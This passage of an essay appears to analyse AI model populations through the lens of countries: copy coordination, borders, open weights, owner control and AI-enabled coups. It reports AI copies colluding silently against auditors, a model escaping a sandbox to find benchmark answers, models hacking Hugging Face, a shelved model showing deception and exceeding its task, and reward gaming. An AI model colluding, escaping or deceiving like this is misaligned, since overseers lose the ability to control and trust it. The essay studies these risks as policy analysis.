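Language models don't always find such a rule on their own. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect eight balls without communicating, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy reached for it. With randomness turned off, they never finished. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the copies couldn't tell from the titles which balls were theirs. After each collision, both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Asking each copy to predict its partner helped somewhat, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time on tasks where the two had to split up. The copies did best when each first worked out a division of labour for the whole team and then took the part that went with its title. This method succeeded 99.6%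 of the time across the full set of tasks, compared with 71.1% for predicting the partner.

Copies of a model are better than people at matching each other's answers but worse at giving different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When matching an unseen partner earned a reward, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When the reward was for differing, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but too many of them chose the same one.

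Copies may even be able to resolve a conflict of interest because they are alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more by defecting, so the textbook answer is to defect. But two deterministic copies facing the same choice will choose alike, so they get either 2 each or 1 each. If a player expects its partner to make the same choice with probability p, it can expect 2p from cooperating and 3 − 2p from defecting, so cooperation looks better when p is above three-quarters.

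Philosophers dispute this reasoning. It holds under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence about what its copy will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found language models on both sides. They told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, from 0 to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, typically reasoning that its partner was a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and never cooperated above that. So telling copies how alike they are can lead those of one model to cooperate and those of another to defect.

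*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games without communication. Each model was told only that the other players ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 equal to a standard benchmark for uncoordinated players. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every two-player game. Smaller models did well when players had to choose the same option, but several scored below −0.5 when players had to choose different options. In games with four to six players and three options each, most of the smaller models scored below the benchmark nearly everywhere. The two strongest models were left out of these larger games to save money, so the results don't show whether large groups of capable copies would also fail.

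Copies of a model may cooperate out of a habit that anyone could exploit, rather than out of loyalty to one another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that in a group of copies of one model, agents that weigh the stakes and agents that cooperate out of habit can play identically. In its experiments with scripted partners who made every contribution a loss, none of the models stopped contributing, even though self-interest would require them to stop.

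### Copies in larger groups

Most of the experiments so far allowed only one choice or kept the agents silent, but copies that meet repeatedly can develop customs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents running on the same model play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and didn't know it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

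Tests of single agents did not reliably predict which letter a group would settle on. Some models had no measurable preference at the start, but their groups developed one through the agents' meetings and settled on certain letters far more often than chance would predict.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on one of two letters and added agents that always used the other. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In the 2% case, one stubborn agent in a group of 48 was enough. A unanimous population of copies can therefore be very easy to convert. This is not quite factional politics, because every agent gained from agreement and none had any reason to care which letter the group used.

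Most work needs more than a shared custom, because one agent has to hand its results to another. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied this in records of teams of language-model agents built on seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection has 1,642 records and 14 kinds of failure, in three groups: bad system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would solve these problems, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when badly structured (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). The same point fits Allison's account of the missile crews in Cuba.

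Agents have improved since then. The 950 that searched for enzymes completed a very large job, but its parts hardly depended on one another. A military campaign or a takeover of a government would involve many more handovers. Copies that can talk, keep records and appoint a coordinator could probably manage them, as human organisations do. Their unity would then depend on their organisation as well as their shared weights, and an organisation can break down or be taken over by someone who would misuse it.

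### Can AIs keep one another in check?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives three reasons for doubting the hope that many AI systems will restrain each other as rival states and branches of government do. AI companies use much the same training methods, which "may fail in a correlated way". Training is so expensive that most systems may come from a handful of base models. And where attack is easier than defence, a few bad instances might do terrible damage even if all the others are good. He adds that the balance of power among humans has also come close to failing.

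States also have a motive to resist a would-be conqueror, because they would lose their independence. A copy has nothing obvious to lose if another copy gains power, so it will resist only if its training or instructions give it a reason to.

The best reply to Amodei is that a checker can work even if it shares the values of the system it checks and isn't completely independent of it. Auditors often come from the same schools as bookkeepers, but they can check the books because they have a different job, see the accounts and report to somebody else. Models with correlated errors can also still differ in when they are wrong. Kohli's nine models were all wrong together only about one time in twenty. A majority vote wasted most of that diversity. Letting any single model raise an alarm would have used it, but people would have had to sort through many false alarms.

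Mixed groups can also get uncooperative members to contribute. In one experiment by Seyedin and colleagues, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, working without a manager, kept up 99.5% cooperation for 20 rounds, although Qwen gave nothing when it played only with copies of itself. Groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, the other model that tended to give little, did worse, and by the last round those two were contributing almost nothing.

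This reply answers much of Amodei's first reason, at least for ordinary mistakes. Deliberate collusion is harder to rule out. A copy that audits another copy can protect it by staying silent, and if both are inclined to stay silent, they don't need to plan or communicate. This is a matching task, which copies are good at. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users, and some of their models cooperated even when the similarity score supposedly came from coin tosses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covered 25 models, found that most did not cooperate more with other models than with their own copies. A company that wants an honest auditor should therefore choose a model from a different developer, and perhaps not tell it whose work it is auditing.

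Amodei's second reason limits that advice, because a different developer may have started from the same base model. The advice doesn't address his third reason at all, because an alarm helps only if people can act before the damage is done, and auditors cannot recall a virus that one instance has already helped someone release. Checks among AIs are worth building, but somebody has to design them, since they will not arise just because there are many AIs.

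### Mistakes in both directions

Winning over moderates is likely to achieve less in an AI population than in ordinary politics. A human official who changes sides usually stays changed and may bring friends along, but an instance persuaded in conversation changes only for that session, and the next one starts afresh. A failed attack is also unlikely to lead the AI population to bring down whoever ordered it. Galtieri faced rivals and an angry public. In an AI country, the human owners are the people most likely to suffer for a failure, so such pressure would have to be applied to them.

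The mistake is more serious when it concerns refusal. The plotters of 1991 needed many officers to obey, and those officers had different consciences and fears. A plotter with an army of copies needs only one set of instructions that works on the model, and can test thousands of versions in private first. Depending on whether the model's training holds, either almost every copy will refuse or very few will. For the same reason, requiring ten copies to approve a dangerous order adds little protection.

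Expecting no politics leads to other errors. The adviser might test one fresh instance and assume that the rest will behave the same way, including those with long memories or rival employers. The adviser might also mistake one instance's promise for a promise from the whole population, although the others have no record of it. Defence planners might assume that millions of copies will coordinate perfectly from the first minute, when the copies may need time and messages to divide up the work. Guards who treat the population as a single unit will watch for a change across all of it, when an intruder may only need to take over one instance and let it talk to the others.

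## Borders: where an AI population is located

An intruder trying to take over an AI instance can send it a message from anywhere, without crossing a frontier. Human countries base much of their strategy on frontiers. A government knows that foreign troops have gone too far when they cross one. A frontier also gives an attacker a target, a defender a line to hold, and both armies an obvious place to stop. Outsiders depend on frontiers as well. In October 1962 the US Navy could turn back ships carrying weapons to Cuba because Cuba is an island and the weapons had to come by sea. Containment, the American policy of stopping Soviet power from spreading, needed a line to define what counted as spreading. Deterrence usually requires a valuable target at a known location.

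The datacenter in Amodei's phrase is only part of where an AI population is located. A human country's people, their knowledge and most of their work are in one place, while an AI population consists of chips, weights and work that can each be somewhere else. Suppose a company in Lyon has an instance repair its payroll software. The chips and weights are in Iowa, with a backup of the weights in Oregon and perhaps a stolen copy that nobody has noticed. The work happens on a server in Lyon.

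In August 2026, K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and found a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The escape didn't require anyone to move a chip or copy the model's weights, which shows how easily an AI's work can move without them.

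| Part of the population | Where it is | Which methods still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A limited number of large, visible sites | Export controls, inspection, sabotage, threats of attack |
| Weights | Wherever somebody has saved the file | Guarding the file and testing the model before release; nothing afterwards gets every copy back |
| Work | In the firms, homes and government offices that use it | Domestic law on who may use AI, for what, and who pays for harm |

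### Chips have addresses

Large datacenters are hard to hide and even harder to move. The biggest ones use about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor generates, and satellites can photograph their substations and cooling equipment. Governments can therefore use two familiar methods against the chips inside, cutting off supplies or threatening the site.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Those rules mostly depended on where the chips were sent, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a datacenter in a third country without any chip entering China. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, using advanced chips in a datacenter also requires a licence if the site provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according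 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers there. The border is now defined partly by companies' headquarters and ownership instead of by territory, so a Chinese-owned firm is outside it even when the chips it rents are in Norway.

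Restricted chips still cross this border. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). For a rough estimate of the AI population they could support, suppose that 1.5 gigawatts powers a million chips, each performing 100 trillion operations a second when generating text. A model that uses 104 billion parameters for each token, as Moonshot's latest does, needs about 208 billion operations per token, so a worker producing 10 tokens a second needs about 2 trillion operations a second. Each chip could then support about 50 workers, and a million chips could support about 50 million.

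The match with Amodei's figure is a coincidence, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. These workers would also run at human speed and would not be geniuses. Still, a blockade that stops most chips may let through enough to run an AI population the size of a country's.

Export controls on chips can be worth having even if some chips get through, as long as they slow a rival down. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites a CNBC report that tighter chip restrictions, together with limits on copying American models' abilities, could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. Chinese analysts in the article expect some loss of computing power, but also think that demand for cheap AI services could speed up the move to domestic chips. If they are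 right, the controls will cover a shrinking share of the chips China uses for AI.

### Threatening a datacenter

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to the same buildings. They expect that if one state seemed close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it could be used to dominate them. If every state expects this, none gains by racing ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep chips from those who might misuse them, they also propose that governments track chips after sale, partly through features that report a chip's location.

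The inference from countries to AI holds here because the owner of an AI, like a country, has something expensive at a known address. The threat may still fail. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the arguments, breaks the case of China threatening American AI projects into three steps. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Treating the steps as largely independent gives about a 25% chance of all three.

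Several things could prevent this. China might fear retaliation, or never find a clear moment to act, because a company can enlarge its training runs a little at a time. The United States might move training underground or spread it over many sites. Delaney responds that computing power is currently very concentrated, and that protecting it would take long enough for China to catch up.

Better protection could also make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should want datacenters far from cities and military bases, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed to leave most of their territory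 undefended against missiles so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

Any attack on a datacenter destroys less than an attack on a country would. If the owner has saved the weights elsewhere, the same population can start again on other chips. So threats of attack can delay the training of the next model and limit how many instances of the present one run, but they do little to eliminate a model that already exists. *Against racing to AGI* similarly predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress as a whole but not halt it permanently.

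### Weights travel

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. A pocket-sized drive can hold them, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under 40 minutes. A thief takes a copy, so the owner still has the weights and may not notice the theft. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could keep its weights from a superpower, though they want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

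Weak security may even make an attack on a datacenter less likely because, as Delaney notes, a government confident of stealing the leader's model weights has less reason to fear falling far behind. But a thief with few chips could run only a small AI population, so stealing weights doesn't cancel an advantage in computing power.

An AI population's abilities can also leave through the work it produces. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In a July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. Countries also copy one another's exports, but a developer can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers to a large number of questions, which isn't possible with an export like a jet engine.

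### The day after Kimi's release

A company can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. People call such models open-weight or open, and call the others closed. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 on 17 July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot therefore had a practical reason to publish, since other organisations could run a published model on their own chips.

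Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services from 23 October and published the weights in early November. The model was close to the best then on sale. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison called this the first time that a model due for open release had scored so highly against the frontier. Publishing weights would work the same way for a model that was a genius in Amodei's sense, which Kimi is not.

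Before the release, containing Kimi meant taking fairly ordinary measures. Customers reached the model through services that Moonshot controlled, so Moonshot could watch sessions, close accounts, retrain the model or switch it off. A foreign government could pressure Moonshot or the Chinese government.

The day after Moonshot released the model's weights, no government could recall them. A government could ask the website hosting the weights to remove them, but people who had already downloaded them could still share them. Destroying every computer Moonshot owned would hinder work on its next model but leave those downloads intact. Sealing China's border would not contain the model, because copies were already on both sides.

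Chips would still limit how many instances anyone could run. Holding 2.8 terabytes of weights in memory takes about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. That is too many for most hobbyists, but a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could rent them. By the earlier estimate, 15 chips might support several hundred workers, while a million workers would need about 20,000 chips. A government that watches large clusters has a fair chance of noticing 20,000 chips but very little chance of noticing 15.

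American controls don't reach all those clusters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for the model on its chips. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad. Publishing the weights could make this easier, since a Norwegian company that runs Kimi for Norwegian customers doesn't appear to be supplying computing power to a Chinese one.

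Containment therefore fails for some of Amodei's worries sooner than for others. A dictator trying to dominate the world would probably need an enormous AI population, and so many chips. A terrorist might need only one instance that gives good advice. Governments have to guard against the terrorist either by acting before the weights are public or by protecting the likely targets, through repairing software and preparing for epidemics.

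Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, and the published version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material made the release somewhat safer, but the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone with enough chips can also try to train the missing material back in, and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

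In June, Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed", as they can with aircraft. An aviation authority can ground every plane of a faulty type, but an AI regulator could only block a release of open weights, not reverse it. In a July statement, Amodei accepted that nobody can withdraw published weights, and called for safety tests before any sufficiently capable model is released. He added that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them.

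### Did the word "country" hide the open models?

Some readers have complained that *The Adolescence of Technology* does not discuss open models, even though many of its defences assume that a company runs the model. Classifiers and monitoring do little when users can run the weights on their own machines without them. The June essay doesn't discuss open models either.

Comparing an AI population to a country could plausibly lead readers to overlook that the population can be copied. There is only one of each country, so a reader who imagines 50 million people in one place will ask what they want and who commands them, but is unlikely to ask what happens when thousands of strangers each download their own copy of that population.

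But other explanations fit the evidence better. *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by researchers, drew the same complaint, although it is mostly about companies and the speed of their research. Its defenders replied that closed models would be far enough ahead to neutralise any threat from open ones. Kimi's score makes such a lead harder to count on, at least among models the public can use.

Amodei gives a different reason in his July statement. He discusses open models at length but ranks the danger from them second. His first concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression, and he considers whether the weights are open "irrelevant" to this. He writes that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. He also opposes banning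 open models and denies accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business.

Someone with these priorities would have said little about open models under any framing, and may have liked the word "country" because rival states were already the main worry. The framing probably hid this omission from readers more than it caused it. The omission matters most for misuse by terrorists, because the January essay's remedies for that misuse depend heavily on keeping the model on a company's computers.

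### AIs as immigrants

AIs work inside existing countries, and some writers prefer to describe them as immigrants. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes AI immigrants who need no visas and travel at the speed of light. In *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that advanced AI fits the picture of immigration that conservatives fear, in which newcomers who may not share the locals' values work cheaply, take the locals' jobs and end up controlling everything, while half the locals befriend and help them. Grace takes no position on whether this describes human immigrants, but thinks AI would be worse than what conservatives fear, because its values may be far stranger, its labour far cheaper and its numbers far larger.

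Employers and households invite AI in, so the comparison to immigrants fits better than the idea that AI is abroad, waiting to attack. It could gain influence through jobs and friendships without anyone crossing a defended border. On this view, a government would look to labour law, liability and rules about which AI systems its own offices may use. In July, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, which would resemble an immigration rule. Amodei objects that such a ban would restrict legitimate businesses, while the people likely to misuse a model would ignore it.

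The comparison is wrong about how many AIs a government approves at once and how they come to be in the country. Immigration officers decide about one person at a time, but a government that approves a model approves as many instances as the available chips can run. An instance of Kimi on a server in Ohio also started there, from a file that entered the United States perhaps months earlier, so the instance itself never crossed the border.

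The economics of immigration doesn't carry over to AI either. Studies mostly find that immigration has small effects on local wages, partly because immigrants create work for others when they rent homes and buy food. An AI instance buys nothing for itself, and payment for its work goes to whoever runs it, possibly in another country, so this local spending is largely missing. The record of human immigration is therefore poor evidence that AI won't cause mass unemployment, though this doesn't prove that it will.

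Immigrants also change gradually as they live among their neighbours, and their children often grow up with local habits. A developer can change the behaviour of every instance it runs with one update, regardless of what local people want. It can also withdraw every instance at once, whereas a whole population of human immigrants would not leave together. A country whose hospitals depended on a foreign company's model could lose much of its medical workforce in an afternoon. Its government might well prefer a model with published weights that runs on chips inside the country, and Amodei acknowledges that open models give customers greater control.

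## Sovereignty: who controls the AI population

An AI population has owners, who have more power over it than anyone has over a foreign nation. Its developer trains the model, gives it instructions, and can pause, alter or delete it. A company could withdraw a country's entire AI medical workforce in an afternoon. States often give way to creditors, allies and stronger neighbours, but no higher authority has the right to dismiss a nation's people, and nobody knows how to retrain them the way a developer retrains a model.

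Whether owners keep control of their AIs determines whom other governments have to deal with. If they do, the AI population carries out the plans of a company or government, and other governments have to deter or bargain with that owner rather than with "the AI country". If owners lose control, a very large number of capable agents are acting without anyone's command, and the comparison with a country starts to fit.

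Diplomats have faced a similar problem with puppet states. Manchukuo, founded in north-east China in 1932, had a flag, ministers and a former Chinese emperor at its head, but Japanese officials ran its ministries. A government that wanted something from Manchukuo had to work out which Japanese to ask, because Japan's garrison in the region had begun the conquest without the approval of the cabinet in Tokyo. Control of an AI population could likewise rest with a board, a chief executive, a ministry or a few engineers with access to the weights.

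### If owners keep control

An obedient AI population is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but it could make dictatorship easier. Rulers have always depended on other people's willingness to obey, and obedient AI could replace those people. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed are stronger than those who govern them, so every government rests on opinion. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

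The Soviet commanders who held back in 1991 are one example of this restraint, and civilians can provide it too. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, took Berlin with the help of mutinous troops. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days, although his soldiers still held the streets.

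*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can replace those people, who might refuse orders, with systems built to be loyal only to the leader. Someone with enough influence over a model's training might give it a secret loyalty, which later models could inherit if the compromised one helps to build them. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself, which would make it better at planning, weapons design and hacking than anyone who might resist. The plotters could be a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company.

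The risk that someone will refuse an order restrains a coup much more when it needs many people who decide independently. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers to obey, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the same 100 jobs are held by copies of an AI model that has a 95% chance of accepting the order, the chance that all of them obey is close to 95%, because the copies will nearly always answer alike.

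Real officers watch one another, so the figure for humans is too low. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters hurry to capture the broadcasting station. A coup can succeed with few committed supporters if everyone believes it is succeeding. But if one regiment publicly refuses, the others can turn against the coup too, and plotters with an obedient AI force wouldn't face that danger within their own ranks.

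One objection is that people still make up armies and run power stations and datacenters. Davidson and colleagues reply that plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Strikes like the one that kept Kapp from governing Berlin in 1920 would also lose much of their force in an economy where AI did most of the work, so a similar coup might succeed. Another objection is that the defenders would have AI too, which is a good reply if several groups have models of similar strength but a poor one if one group is far ahead and hiding it. The argument seems right that AI would make it easier for a small group to seize power, but it doesn't establish when a group could do so.

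In June, Amodei made the same point about a fully automated drone army, which might follow unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to reject. He proposed banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. For those used abroad, he suggested that a court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or that designers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. A court's switch would help only if the judges heard about the abuse in time and the people maintaining the weapons had not disconnected it. But a plotter would still have to win over some more people, which is also how the older restraint worked.

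A ruler who seizes power this way also takes a large risk, because doing so could make it easier for the AI to take power from the ruler. By removing the officers and officials who might have refused, the ruler also removes most of the people who could have noticed the AI misbehaving and stopped it. If the AI turns out to have aims of its own, it will already control the army.

### Mercenaries, colonies and a company with an army

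Some groups in history resemble an owned AI population more closely than an independent country does. In his January essay, Amodei describes AI that serves any customer as "a country of mercenaries", but real mercenaries were often less obedient. When the Duke of Milan died in 1447, the citizens set up a republic and hired the captain Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians, came to terms with them, and blockaded Milan until its citizens accepted him as duke in 1450.

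An AI instance earns no wages and cannot take a better offer, so the counterpart to Sforza is the AI company, which supplies the force and can decide whom it works for. Milan was in danger because it had no other army. A government that depends on a single developer for its military AI is in much the same position, even if every instance does exactly what the developer wants. Buying from two developers, or keeping a model the government can run itself, would reduce the danger.

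A government's control over a colony can weaken even while the law stays the same. London appointed most governors of its American colonies and could annul colonial laws, but elected assemblies often controlled the governors' pay. Distance weakened London's control further. "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution", Edmund Burke told Parliament in 1775. An AI's owner can send an order in milliseconds, but the AI's speed can create a similar delay. If a supervisor checks once a day, instances running at ten times human speed go the equivalent of ten days without supervision.

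France's treatment of the American rebels suggests a test for when to treat a dependent population as a party in its own right. France secretly supplied the rebels from 1776, but didn't sign treaties with them until 1778, after they had forced a British army to surrender at Saratoga. By then they had shown that they could keep going against Britain's will. The equivalent for AI would be a population that kept running after its owner had seriously tried to stop it. That would be harder for AI than it was for the Americans, who had their own farms, guns and assemblies, because AI instances depend on other people's chips and electricity.

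Amodei mentions the East India Company as a firm that took on some features of a state. The company, an English trading business founded in 1600, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 250,000 men. Indian rulers fought wars and signed treaties with it much as they would with a kingdom. Its history shows that a company that owns an AI population could act like a government, and that outsiders may have to deal with the company directly.

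Parliament took control of the East India Company slowly. It began to regulate the company's rule in 1773, set up a board to supervise it in 1784, and transferred India to the Crown only in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's own soldiers. A government today could take control of an AI company much faster, because the staff, bank accounts and many of the datacenters are within its territory. But the East India Company lost India 93 years after it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and an AI company's power could grow a great deal in two or three years. Reformers also could not count on a mutiny to prompt change if the company's AI workforce obeyed every order.

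### How far owners had control in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

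The episode is evidence both for and against OpenAI's control over its models. OpenAI trained a model that it described as the best available at software engineering and cybersecurity, but the model behaved in ways the company didn't want. OpenAI found the problem and kept the model off the market, and no one reported that the model was able to prevent this. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

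OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after unreleased AI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used the pause to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. An owner that can halt and restart its most important project on its own schedule still has a good deal of control, although the hack shows that this control had gaps.

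The news site Axios published a more alarming account in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources also described these models as far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models.

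Mills gives two reasons why the problem may grow with capability. Companies train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward without doing what the developer intended. Researchers have relied on the reasoning that models write out before they act, but according to the sources, it has become a less faithful guide to what the most advanced models are doing. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

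The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Companies also design tests to find weaknesses, so a model that is hard to control in a test has not necessarily escaped control. The employees were debating whether to release the models, keep them for internal use or stop training, and the companies could still choose any of these. Yet two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and neither company denied its substance. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

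The evidence looks less contradictory once one separates the powers that make up owner control, which were in very different condition by late 2026.

| The owner's power | How well it held in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train | Unevenly: GPT-6.1 Astra gained abilities but behaved worse than its predecessor on two tests |
| Instruct | Mostly, though some models went beyond their assigned tasks |
| Pause | Well: OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks |
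| Alter | Fairly well: OpenAI replaced the shelved model with one it was willing to release |
| Delete | Well for weights that only the owner has, but not at all for published or stolen copies |

Owners could still decide whether a model ran, but they were less sure what it would do while running. No state is in that position. The nearest human equivalent may be a ship whose crew sometimes ignores orders but whose owner still controls the fuel. A foreign government should deal with the owner but should not assume that the owner can guarantee how the crew will behave.

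### Partial control

The owner's power to pause an AI population could also become useless without anyone taking it away. Suppose a government runs its tax office, hospitals and air defence on one model, and has let go the people who used to do those jobs. The government can still lawfully switch the model off, but doing so would bring the country close to collapse. Both the company that supplies the model and a model with aims of its own would gain a lot from this dependence. The government could keep its power to pause usable, at some expense, by regularly practising running essential services without the model.

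Control can also be split among several parties. A developer trains a model, another company runs it in its datacenters, a customer writes the instructions for a particular job, and a government can order any of them to stop. When they disagree, who controls the AI depends on which power in the table is in question. This division can protect the public, because anyone plotting to misuse the AI would need help from more than one organisation. It can also leave a gap in oversight if each party assumes that another is watching.

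The open models discussed in the previous section are an extreme case of divided ownership. After Moonshot published Kimi's weights, everyone who ran them owned a separate population that they could instruct and shut down themselves. An adviser would face thousands of small owners instead of one country, and could not negotiate with them all. Dividing the ownership would also do nothing to prevent a correlated failure, in which many owners lost control at around the same time.

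Partial control creates a problem for outsiders as well. If an AI system belonging to one state breaks into another's power grid, and the first state insists that the system acted without orders, the victim may be unable to tell whether that is true. International law already holds states responsible for soldiers and officials who exceed their instructions while acting in their official capacity, under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. Extending this rule to AI would give governments a strong reason to keep their systems under control, and remove most of the benefit of pretending they had lost it. The rule would help less if a state really had lost control, because punishing the state wouldn't enable it to stop the attack.

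### A model that refuses its owner

An AI population could also be obedient in most things but refuse to help anyone seize power. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. In the new constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is meant to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they are acting openly.

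Anthropic also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or bad values that it cannot detect. Claude may still refuse an order and explain why, so its owner does not wholly control it. But it should not resist by lying, sabotaging the work, copying itself elsewhere or fighting retraining or shutdown. Even if Claude had strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic itself, it should only stop helping and become passive.

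As long as people cannot verify a model's values, it is sensible to let the model refuse some orders but have its owner keep the power to stop it. A model with good values can then refuse to help its owner harm the public, and the owner can shut down a model with bad values. A model that refuses too often would be a nuisance, but one that used force against a government it judged illegitimate would be a new political power, and the comparison with a country would fit it fairly well.

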